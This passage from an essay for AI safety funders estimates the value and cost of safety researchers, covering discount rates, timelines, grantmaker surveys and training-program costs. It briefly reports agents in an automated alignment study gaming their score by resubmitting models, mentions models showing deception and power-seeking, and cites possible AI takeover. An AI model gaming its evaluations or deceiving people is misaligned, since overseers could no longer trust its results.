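The baselines are also generous because they assume that the scientist would do nothing relevant to safety without the money. Many research grants go to people who already work on safety, so those grants add less safety work.

### What a later year is worth

The research discount rate is how much less a year of research is worth if it is done one year later. CAIS used 20%. A student about to enter the third year of college might finish a PhD in eight years, and at 20%, a research year at that point is worth 0.8⁸ = 0.17 of a year today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable every year would instead value that later year at 1.2⁸ = 4.3 times as much as a year today, which is about 26 times the value at CAIS's rate.

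Discounting greatly reduces the value of a long career. In the made-up student program, the 20% discount rate cuts the 58 years of work to the equivalent of 2.9 years, so the yield falls from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 2.9.

The discount rate matters less when comparing programs whose participants start research at about the same time. All three professional programs drop by a factor of about 14 at the last stage of the model, so their order stays the same. The rate can change how student programs rank against professional ones, and if it is low enough, the undergraduate stipends rank above every other program. Among the student programs, the student group ranks first at very high rates, because some of its members are already doing PhDs, and joint last at very low rates.

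CAIS justifies its 20% discount rate mostly by how fields grow. New research topics often grow exponentially at first, and a person who joins a field of three has far more influence on its direction than one who joins a field of 300. If interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had started a year earlier, it might have 20% more researchers today. The modelers thought even 30% was plausible, and that an earlier arrival of advanced AI would raise the rate further.

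The case for later research is that the most useful safety work may need models and concepts that don't exist yet. One forum commenter thought that most safety work so far was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. CAIS answered that existing language models already showed some deception and power-seeking, so researchers could study those problems without waiting. That answer has held up, but it only shows that research is possible now, and research could still be more productive next year.

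*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research keeps some value, because people can hand it to AI systems once those can do research. A critic replied that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but that short timelines still make such work perhaps ten times less useful, since the same hours could go to the safety of existing models.

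A preference for spending more now doesn't mean that spending should peak now. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* favors spending more now, yet in its model the heaviest spending begins only after the single most likely arrival date of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). This makes some sense if the field is growing faster than the chance that AGI is still to come is shrinking, though one reader wondered whether it was a reason to reject the model. The model's discount rate of about 2% seems to cover only existential risks other than AI, so it shouldn't be compared with CAIS's 20%.

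### The cost of starting late

A funder who distrusts a 20% rate based on how fields grow can get a discount rate from a more direct question. How likely is it, each year, that further human research on alignment stops mattering? That could happen because AI systems have taken over the work, because someone has solved the problem or because a catastrophe has already occurred. Call this yearly chance h. The chance that research still matters after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, and adding this up over all the years from the start date d gives

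expected useful years = (1 − h)ᵈ / h

At h = 20%, someone who starts now can expect 1/0.2 = 5 useful years, even if they are willing to work indefinitely. Someone who starts in three years can expect 0.8³ × 5, or about 2.6, so the delay removes almost half of the expected useful years.

At a 20% annual discount, a career starting today is worth at most five time-discounted years, and ten years of work are worth about 4.5. Holton, who had evaluated a training program called AI Safety Camp, assumed that a new researcher was worth ten. At $30,000 per researcher, that came to 333 QARYs per $1 million. Using 4.5 instead, and counting half of the participants as scientists and the rest as zero, lowers the result to about 75. A three-year wait before they start would roughly halve that.

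A funder can also use this calculation to combine both views about timing. If there is a 20% chance each year that research stops mattering, but research that still matters becomes 20% more useful each year, its expected value is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 per year, so the discount rate is 4% rather than 20%.

### Timelines and training times

If human research has a 20% chance each year of ceasing to matter, the odds are about even that it will do so within three years. Most people in 2023 would have considered that early. Some current forecasts are much earlier, and others are much later.

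The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its dates several times this year. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. The November update responded to a METR report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to that report. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster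 Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to superhuman ability at everything else may depend on slow work, such as collecting data in other fields. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* have a much longer timeline, with a median forecast of AGI by 2050. Funders should be careful about relying on that date, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

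None of these forecasters predicted when human alignment research will stop mattering, and it could stay useful for some time after AGI. But if a funder treats the two events as the same, a median of 2050 implies a yearly chance of about 3%, and the November forecast implies about 50%. The table applies those illustrative rates, and CAIS's 20%, to a researcher who works for ten years:

| Yearly chance that research stops mattering | Start now | Start in 1 year | Start in 3 years | Start in 8 years |
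|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Suppose the same money could pay for either one year of an existing researcher's work, starting now, or the training of a newcomer who will be equally good and work for ten years. Training is the better buy wherever the table shows a value above 1. At a 3% discount rate, it is much better, even for an undergraduate who needs eight years to finish a PhD. At 20%, it is better if the newcomer is ready in three years but worse if it takes eight. At 50%, the two options are equal if the newcomer is productive within a year, as an experienced engineer might be after a program like MATS, and training is much worse for anyone slower.

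Training time also affects the choice between doing safety research directly and taking a job that brings others into the field. Goldowsky-Dill, who was comparing the two, thought the field-building job might take at least a few years to add even one researcher. With a three-year wait and a 20% annual discount rate, the job has to add about two people's worth of research to match one person working directly. At 50%, it has to add eight people's worth. Goldowsky-Dill's rough numbers still favored the field-building job, though that went against the writer's gut feeling.

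A funder who can't choose between discount rates of 3% and 50% should calculate a researcher's value at each rate and average the results, because averaging the rates first exaggerates the harm of delay. At the average rate of 26.5%, a three-year delay removes 60% of a researcher's value. But if each rate is equally likely to be right, the delay reduces the expected value of a ten-year career from 5.4 useful years to 4.1, a loss of only 23%. Most of the useful years come from the scenario with long timelines, where the delay does little harm. Uncertainty about timelines therefore counts against slow training programs less than it first appears to. This assumes that a research year is worth the same in both scenarios. If AI arrives in 2028, there will be less safety research in total before then, and each year of it may matter much more.

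### Work the unit doesn't count

The QARY model gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A policy group that persuaded a government to require safety tests would score zero unless it also produced technical research. CAIS called this the unit's most important limitation, but a funder could easily forget it when looking at a ranked table. Policy work would come last in that table because of how the unit is defined, however much it reduced risk.

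The model also leaves out benefits other than research, which may be unfair to Atlas, since AI safety was only part of what the fellowship taught. And it treats programs separately, although a student group may be why a scholarship gets good applicants.

A funder can compare research with policy work by setting an exchange rate between QARYs and policy work directly, without converting both into basis points of risk. For example, a year of work by the baseline scientist, an outstanding researcher working on trojans, costs $500,000 and is worth 84 QARYs. A funder who would rather have a $500,000 policy team's year of work than the scientist's values the team's year at more than 84 QARYs.

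## What one more researcher adds, and what funders would pay

A funder can count research years to see how much work its money buys. To compare a training place with a policy grant, it also needs a dollar value for one more researcher, which it can get in two ways. It can estimate how much the researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe and multiply that by what it will pay per basis point of risk reduction. Or it can ask grantmakers how much money they would give up for a researcher. The first method can give anything from $18,000 to tens of millions, depending on the inputs. The second gives $125,000 to $10 million, mostly toward the lower end.

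### Why the next researcher adds less than the average

Suppose, for illustration, that AI safety research's chance of preventing an existential catastrophe rises evenly with the logarithm of the field's size, from zero at 100 people to a maximum of 10% at 100,000. Every doubling then adds the same amount, and it takes about ten doublings to get from 100 to 100,000, so each one adds about a percentage point. The first doubling takes 100 new people and the last takes 50,000.

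With N people in the field, the model gives

chance of success = 10% × ln(N / 100) / ln(1,000)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of that curve is what the next person adds:

value of the next researcher = 10% / (6.9 × N)

because ln(1,000) is about 6.9. In a field of 1,500 people, the next researcher adds 0.097 basis points, or about a tenth of one. Dividing the whole 10% by 1,500 gives an average of 0.67 basis points, which is seven times too high.

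Part of that error comes from crediting today's 1,500 people with the full 10% chance of success. In this model they have a 3.9% chance, and the rest depends on people who haven't joined yet. The correct average is 0.26 basis points per person, which is still 2.7 times what the next person adds.

| Field size | Chance of success | Average per person (basis points) | Next person (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
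| 300 | 1.6% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1,500 | 3.9% | 0.26 | 0.097 |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | 0.11 | 0.029 |
| 15,000 | 7.3% | 0.048 | 0.0097 |

A widely read table from 2022 on the value of a safety career made the averaging mistake. It gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where safety work matters, then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A reader objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of 1,000. In the logarithmic model, they have 70% of it. The table's author accepted the point and added a correction based on how much the field would lose at half its size, assuming that each further person adds slightly less than the last. If half the field would keep 70% of the benefit, the next person adds about 38% as much as the average researcher under this correction.

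Another reader doubted that anyone could know the shape of the curve. A brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone, while an organization built around that person might, so returns could rise for a while before they fall. The objection is fair, and the data don't rule it out. The logarithm is a reasonable default because people tend to pick the most promising projects first. The estimate depends much more on the 10% than on the exact range of researchers. Halving the 10% would halve the estimate, while spreading the 10% over 100 to 10,000 people would mean the next researcher adds 0.14 basis points instead of 0.1.

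### From basis points to dollars

The next researcher is worth about $9.7 million at $100 million per basis point, the price Zhang was comfortable with in 2021. Using the mistaken average would give $67 million. The value falls to $1.9 million at $20 million per basis point, the price an earlier illustrative calculation gave for a richer group of funders.

These figures cover all the work a researcher does before human research stops mattering, because the model includes the number of researchers but not time. If that period averages five years, $9.7 million is about $1.9 million a year. The researcher's salary also has to come out of these amounts.

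The $9.7 million also depends on what the funder's 10% refers to. In the 2022 table, the figure was the chance of success in worlds where AI would otherwise go wrong. If those worlds have a 20% probability (again illustrative), the overall chance is 2%, and the $9.7 million drops to $1.9 million.

### How many people work on AI safety

The value of the next researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so a funder needs a decent estimate of the headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed one, based on a list of organizations and the estimated full-time staff at each. It estimates that about 600 people work in technical safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year. At that rate the whole field would have about 1,400 people by now, and funding has grown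 faster than that, so 1,500 is a reasonable round estimate.

An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that the count covers only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, which leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. It included 10 people at the Berkeley center, while the academic would have said 18. A researcher at a Cambridge center said the count there was too high, because it included 25 people and perhaps a quarter of them worked on anything relevant.

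Safety staff at the AI companies are even harder to count from outside. The list gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about 105 people between them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate for the same three companies plus xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports it as about 373 people out of more than 11,000, including around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat complains that the column never defines who counts, which probably explains much of the gap between the two counts.

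Publication counts suggest a larger field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 1,282 AI safety papers accepted in 2025 at the conferences it studied, up from 34 in 2020. *Brainrot* (2026) used a looser keyword search on leading AI conferences and found more than 2,000. Even if each of the 1,282 papers took only one person-year, producing them would take twice the technical staff on the list. Many of the people who wrote them presumably think of themselves as machine learning researchers who sometimes write about safety.

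If the field has 5,000 people, the next researcher adds 0.029 basis points, worth $2.9 million at $100 million per basis point. But a funder who counts only people working full-time on catastrophic risk might reasonably use 600, which gives $24 million, about eight times as much.

Growth in the field will also lower the value of adding one more researcher. According to a spring 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish safety research fellowships this year, more than the entire headcount above. If most of them found jobs in the field, adding one more researcher would be worth less than half as much by next year. But most may not, because the organizations that would hire them don't have enough senior people to supervise them.

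### A student's calculator

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out whether to go into AI safety or start a company and donate the profits. The student built a calculator that takes the risk of catastrophe, estimates how much one career would reduce it, and converts the lives saved into donations to GiveWell's charities. Its inputs were meant to be skeptical:

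| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | credited, wrongly, to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Fall in that risk per doubling of all research | 5% | the low end of a reader's suggested 5–10% |
| Working years before AGI | 3.6 | graduation in May 2029, AGI around 2033 |
| Output relative to the average researcher | 0.3 in years 1–2, 0.7 in years 3–4, 0.8 later | Norwegian academics, 1989 |
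| Research by the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years | the student's estimate |
| Share nobody else would have done | 30% | judgment |
| People at stake | 90 billion | present and future people, weighted by probability |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell |

The published answer was $13.6 million for the whole career. To match it, the student would have to give GiveWell's charities about $5.1 million a year, after allowing for the chance that AGI makes those donations less useful.

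The seniority multipliers come from a finding that the less productive half of Norwegian academics produced 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. The student assumed that beginners perform like that half. But the study covered tenured faculty, so it compares productive professors with unproductive ones and is weak evidence about beginners. Over 3.6 years, the multipliers give two years at 0.3 and 1.6 years at 0.7, or about 1.7 years of average work.

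A hand calculation gives half the published total. The career is 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years, so if each doubling of research cuts the risk by 5%, the career cuts it by about 0.0008% of its value. Multiplying by the 0.75% risk and the 30% share gives 0.00018 basis points. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 1,700 lives, worth $6.7 million at $4,000 each. The spreadsheet must therefore contain something the write-up leaves out. In the write-up, the annual figure also falls from $5.1 million to $1 million if each doubling cuts the risk by 3% instead of 5%, but it should fall only to about $3 million.

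In May, a member of Samotsvety pointed out a bigger error. The group's actual estimate of the risk, made in 2022, was 25%, which is 33 times the figure in the calculator. The student had also credited the group with an AGI forecast from January 2026 that didn't exist. The student had used Claude to look for sources, had probably not checked the number, and now endorses the post only as an example of what skeptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs looked about right. Nobody has an independent figure to compare the answer with, so an input can be wrong by a factor of 33 without making the answer look odd, which is a bit alarming.

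A safety funder has another reason to be careful with this result. The calculator values one basis point at $36 billion, based on 90 billion people at stake and $4,000 per life. At that rate, 0.00018 basis points are worth $6.7 million, but a funder who pays $100 million per basis point would value them at only $18,000, less than a few months' salary. With the corrected 25% risk, the value to that funder is about $600,000. The calculator was built to compare a safety career with donating to health charities, and it may do that well. Several readers replied that the student should have compared the career with donating to AI safety, where a much smaller donation would match it.

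Readers also suggested that safety research might do harm, for instance by making AI products easier to sell, which would speed up their development. The student proposed assuming a 10% chance of harm, with the harm as large as the benefit would have been. That would lower a researcher's value by only a fifth (90% − 10% = 80%). Funders who put the chance of harm at 40% would have to cut the most they would pay by 80%, and at 50% the researcher's expected value would be zero.

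### What grantmakers would trade for a researcher

In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported asking readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare different ways of helping. He received 61 responses and kept 50. He excluded the others mostly because the respondents failed a question that checked whether they had understood the instructions.

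Respondents valued everything in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS. The median respondent thought $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared their aims was worth eight graduates, which makes a graduate worth $125,000. Alexander warned that the individual answers varied widely and advised using the results only as a very rough starting point.

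Readers then worked out what the other medians implied:

| What the respondents valued | In graduates | At $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| A typical AI policy person | 0.7 | $87,000 |
| A typical AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| A good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| An extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9M |
| Improving one big AI company's safety policies by 5 points | 20 | $2.5M |
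| Improving US AI policy by 5 points | 65 | $8.1M |

The last row attracted the most criticism. One reader, who admitted bias, found it extremely implausible that a 5-point improvement in US AI policy was worth only $8.1 million, or 13 academics. The US government can make binding rules for all the leading developers and has a budget of $6 trillion. Alexander mostly agreed, but suggested that a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to buy such an improvement, since the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential. If so, the respondents had estimated what the improvement would cost, and it could be worth far more.

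The meaning of 5 points is also unclear. Respondents had to imagine US policy shifting from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the outcomes they thought possible, ranked by their own idea of a good outcome. Someone who expects every likely policy to be about equally bad would pay very little for that shift. Another reader complained that the survey's typical policy person was badly underqualified, its extraordinary one was badly overqualified, and it included nobody in between who simply knew how government works.

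So the exchange rates are weak evidence against policy work. But when Alexander separated respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience, their answers differed little, which suggests the technical respondents weren't just favoring their own field.

In 2023, someone asked managers at the Long-Term Future Fund how much extra money in 2028 would be as good as one more full-time safety researcher starting immediately. One manager started with the cost of the least promising alignment researcher worth funding, about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that forever costs $1 million today, which grows to $1.6 million by 2028 at 10% a year, so the manager settled on $1–2 million. The manager thought quite a few people would be worth ten times as much, and a rare few a hundred times as much. A second manager gave a 90% interval of $500,000 to $10 million and called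 it a wild guess.

The first manager's method assumes that the last researcher a fund is willing to pay for is worth exactly what they cost, so the fund gains nothing on net from hiring them. The $1–2 million is the value of the researcher's labor before subtracting their salary. A funder can't treat it as the amount worth spending to train such a researcher, because paying the salary already takes all of that value.

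### Why the prices differ

Alexander's median is for a graduate, while the fund managers priced a full-time researcher. They also gave their answers in 2028 dollars, and the first manager priced a salary that never ends. Rough adjustments can close much of the gap. The $1.6 million is $1 million in 2023 dollars. If there is a 20% chance each year that human research stops mattering, the value of that endless salary falls to about $370,000. If 80% of graduates go on to work in the field, roughly what MATS reports for its alumni, a graduate is worth $290,000. The remaining difference, a bit more than a factor of two, is small for guesses like these.

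Respondents may also have subtracted future salaries without saying so. The survey didn't make clear whether "creating" a researcher meant retraining someone nearly ready or paying for everything that made them a good candidate, and one reader asked whether it covered a whole career.

Alexander asked about a typical researcher in the group, not a marginal one. A MATS staff member noted that $100,000, Alexander's rounded figure, was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which seems to favor expansion strongly. Another reader replied that the last person admitted is worse than the typical one. The staff member thought this lowered the value only a little, perhaps by a fifth at most, because mentors choose their own participants by different criteria and rarely compete for the same people. An extra place sometimes also lets the program take on another mentor. If the difference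 is a fifth, the $125,000 falls to about $100,000 for a marginal graduate.

The dollar value of a researcher also depends on how scarce money is. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, so an extra dollar could fund something good and funders wouldn't give up many dollars for one more person. Funding has since roughly tripled in a year. If the last dollar now does half as much good as it did when Alexander ran the survey, at least two years ago, a graduate of the same quality is worth $250,000.

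None of these adjustments comes close to $9.7 million. In the logarithmic model, the next researcher would be worth $125,000 only if a basis point of risk reduction cost about $1.3 million, or if research had about a 0.13% chance of success instead of 10%. Either the grantmakers believe they can buy risk reduction for far less than Zhang did, or they are much less hopeful about research, or they never thought in basis points. The last seems most likely. A funder with both numbers should treat $9.7 million as a reason to keep looking for good researchers, and $125,000 as closer to what it would have to give up to get them.

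### What AI agents can already do

All of these prices assume that research takes human labor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of that labor AI agents can do. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten known faults, such as deception, flattering users and obeying disguised harmful requests, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

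The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains held up on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults the humans tackled. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans got one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 tries.

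Even so, the agents cost far less than the humans. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. Over a research year of 2,000 hours, that comes to about $8,000 against $300,000. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that didn't.

So a funder should pay very little for a newcomer who would spend the next two years tuning fixes for faults that already have a good test. But the experiment still depended on people. The agents started from a survey of published research, and when Chen and colleagues removed it in one run, the share of the fault that the agents fixed fell from about 29% to 21%. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. Someone also had to choose the faults and the tests, and the agents had no goal to work toward on problems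 without a test. They cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Judging research

Choosing what to work on has been harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human.

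With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test can't show which model has the best judgment. Nearly all scored close to a coin flip, which suggests that none was very good. The human standard isn't especially high either, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussion and filtering. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so the gap may close soon.

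*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four areas went on to publish. The models found the directions researchers were pursuing but rarely the concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked the proposals down most on their chances of success.

Poor judgment matters more when agents produce a lot of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. A person who can catch such errors becomes more valuable as agents produce more research, but if the paper is right, such people will be hard to find.

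### Substitutes and complements

Suppose, in the logarithmic model, that AI substitutes for human researchers, doing the same kind of work as the 1,500 humans and as much of it as 15,000 researchers would. The next human then joins an effective field of 16,500 and adds 0.009 basis points, one eleventh as much as before. At $100 million per basis point, the value of adding that person falls from $9.7 million to about $900,000.

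Suppose instead that AI makes every human researcher eleven times as productive. The field does the same total amount of work as in the previous case, but the next person is also eleven times as productive. With logarithmic returns, that person's higher output exactly offsets the lower value of each extra unit of work, so they still add 0.097 basis points. The extra productivity raises the field's chance of success without changing what one more person adds to it.

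For the price to rise, AI has to do some of the work and leave people as the bottleneck in the rest. If agents can run any experiment cheaply but only 300 people can tell which experiments are worth running or whether to believe the results, then progress depends on those 300. One more of them adds 0.48 basis points, five times as much as the next researcher did before. One more person who can only run experiments adds almost nothing. (The headcounts in all three cases are illustrative.)

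The two experiments from August fit this third case best, at least for now. Hiring managers in AI safety already say that AI has shifted their needs toward senior people who can work without supervision. This makes a newcomer hard to value, because newcomers usually learn judgment by spending years on the kind of work that agents now do for $4 an hour. If judgment takes five years to acquire, and human research has a 20% chance each year of ceasing to matter, a newcomer has about a one-in-three chance of acquiring it while human research still matters. An experienced scientist or engineer who needs only a year has an 80% chance.

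## What it costs a training program to produce a researcher

The median grantmaker in Alexander's survey would trade about $125,000 for one more researcher from a program like MATS. Whether a training place is worth buying at that price depends on what a program spends to add a researcher, which few programs publish. They usually publish the cost of a place or the share of alumni who work in the field. A funder has to put these together with one more input:

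cost per added researcher = total cost / (participants × share who become researchers × share of those who would not have done so anyway)

Suppose a program spends $1 million to train 50 people, or $20,000 per place. If 60% become researchers, and a third of those would not have become researchers without the program, it adds ten researchers at $100,000 each, five times the cost of a place. If only a tenth needed the program to become researchers, it adds three, at about $333,000 each.

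### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small online teams. Each team works part-time on a research project under a mentor and writes up the result. In January 2024, the consultancy Arb Research published an assessment by Holton and Yagudin of the camp's cost per researcher. They tracked the careers of 101 participants from three past camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it, excluding the camp project itself. They then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

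In terms of the formula, 21% became researchers and 38% of those would not have done so anyway, so the camp added about eight researchers per hundred participants. Holton settled on a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. The organizers planned to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on roughly 100 people, which gives four estimates of the cost per added researcher:

| Annual budget | If the camp adds 5% of participants | If it adds 10% |
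|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The uncertainty is wider than the table shows. With eight cases out of 101, sampling error alone allows a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The assessment also surveyed past participants, and four of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed nobody else's career, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%, and at $3,000 a place each added researcher costs about $187,000. At the other extreme, if the camp is credited with all 21 new authors and a place costs $600, each added researcher costs about $2,900.

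The assessment's method of selecting the eight can also err in both directions. It excludes an experienced machine learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp, and it includes a keen student who would have found the field within a year anyway. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp draws on people already interested. One publication is also a low bar for calling someone a researcher.

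Another program's figures give some support to the 5–10% range. The organizers of a 2022 online course on alignment counted 123 graduates working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. They estimated that only 20 of these graduates, or about 6% of all participants, would not be in the field without the course. That is close to the camp's 8%, but both estimates rely on the judgment of people with an interest in the answer.

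The camp's organizers paid Arb $10,000 to do the assessment and commented on a draft. Two of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp with friends in its community, and the assessment uses Leech as its example of a typical researcher the camp produced. But Holton investigated independently, expected to find hardly anyone whose path had changed, and published the 1.6% figure along with the other findings. The counts of people and papers are easy to check and probably sound, though the judgment that eight careers changed deserves less trust.

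### Upskilling grants and later salaries

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with upskilling grants, which pay people to study and practice on their own. These grants paid an average of $53,000 a year, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's records. Holton and Yagudin argued that the camp would cost about the same or less per researcher, even if every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field.

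The $53,000 figure understates the cost of producing a researcher through grants, since many grantees presumably never become researchers or would have become researchers anyway. But it is an annual rate, so it overstates the cost of supporting someone for less than a year. Four months of support costs about $18,000, less than the camp's $30,000.

The two also help people at different stages, so one researcher may need both. A camp participant described leaving a job, spending four months on the camp and learning the basics, going through MATS, and then getting more than 20 months of funding for independent research. At the $80,000 a year that the fund typically paid a researcher, that funding alone comes to about $137,000. The camp may well have been necessary, but its few thousand dollars were a small part of the cost of producing this researcher.

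Salaries matter even more for someone who stays in the field. If human research has a 20% chance each year of ceasing to matter, a ten-year career has 4.5 useful years on average, which cost $360,000 at $80,000 a year. For a funder who pays for both training and salary, doubling the training cost from $30,000 to $60,000 raises the total from $390,000 to $420,000, or only 8%. This funder should care more about how good the researcher is than about the cost of training. The training cost matters most when a company, university or government will pay the salary, because the funder then pays only for the training.

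### What a place at MATS costs

Ryan Kidd, raising money for MATS's 2026 programs, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. For the summer program, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, which leaves $13,800 for housing, meals, travel, staff and other expenses. The autumn fellowship lasts only ten weeks, but MATS gives each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 in total.

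The $40,800 is a marginal cost, the right figure for a funder buying extra places. It is about twice the $20,000 to $25,000 that a MATS staff member's earlier comparison implied. It also leaves out the mentors, whom MATS doesn't pay. In a survey from the winter of 2023–24, 95% of them said that taking on another fellow would cost them progress on their own projects. Suppose an extra fellow takes 30 hours of a mentor's time. If the mentor's research is worth $500,000 a year, that adds $7,500 to the cost. If it is worth ten times as much, the mentor's time costs more than the rest of the fellowship. (The hours and values are illustrative.)

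According to Kidd, 80% of the alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, which makes the cost $51,000 per alumnus in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar share among more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, though without a formal definition of working in AI safety. More than a tenth of those alumni had gone on to another fellowship, so two programs can easily claim credit for the same person.

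The most recent survey published with a response rate is from 2024, when MATS heard from 72 alumni, 46% of those it asked. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or internship or on their own. The share of everyone asked would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing alignment research, and 90% if all of them were.

Neither figure measures how many would have entered the field without MATS. In the survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, but those answers could mean anything from slight doubt to near certainty. And 30% would have come without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to do this work. Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 24% said they would otherwise have been doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have been doing it with one.

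A funder can use other programs' figures to estimate the missing share. At the camp's 38%, an added researcher costs MATS about $134,000. At the online course's 19% (20 of the 105 graduates who moved into the field), the cost is $268,000. The cost would fall below $125,000 only if at least 41% of the alumni in the field were there because of MATS. MATS takes people who are further along than the camp's participants, so its true share may well be lower than 38%, but the researchers it adds may also be better.

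More detailed numbers exist, but they aren't reliable enough for a funder to base a price on. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) analyzes internal data on several cohorts of applicants, but it is unsigned and its publisher is unclear. A page on the same website, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, reports a 2025 survey with 123 replies. For one cohort, its table puts 94% of respondents at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, which can only be right if the categories overlap. The text also ranks connections and a stronger résumé above skills as the main benefits of MATS, while the table ranks skills first.

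### Seventeen programs without a comparison group

In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited what 17 training programs, including MATS and AI Safety Camp, publish about their results. The specialist used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the program's own pages.

| What the program publishes | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
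| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for its survey | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The auditor counted at least $70 million in total funding for the programs. One organization that has raised $35 million reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define those roles or give the number of graduates.

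The auditor also thought the best-funded programs shared the fewest details. Kidd objected that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs didn't need one. That is probably true, but it means funders could get better evidence by asking for it before they pay.

The audit prompted ML4Good (2026), which was not one of the 17, to publish an impact assessment it had previously shown only to a funder. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people at a time. The assessment gives a survey response rate, an adjustment for people who didn't reply, and a full cost per reported outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, but after the bootcamps ran. It still has no comparison group, so it can't say how many of those outcomes would have happened without the bootcamp. It says it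 will aim for a comparison group with its next cohort.

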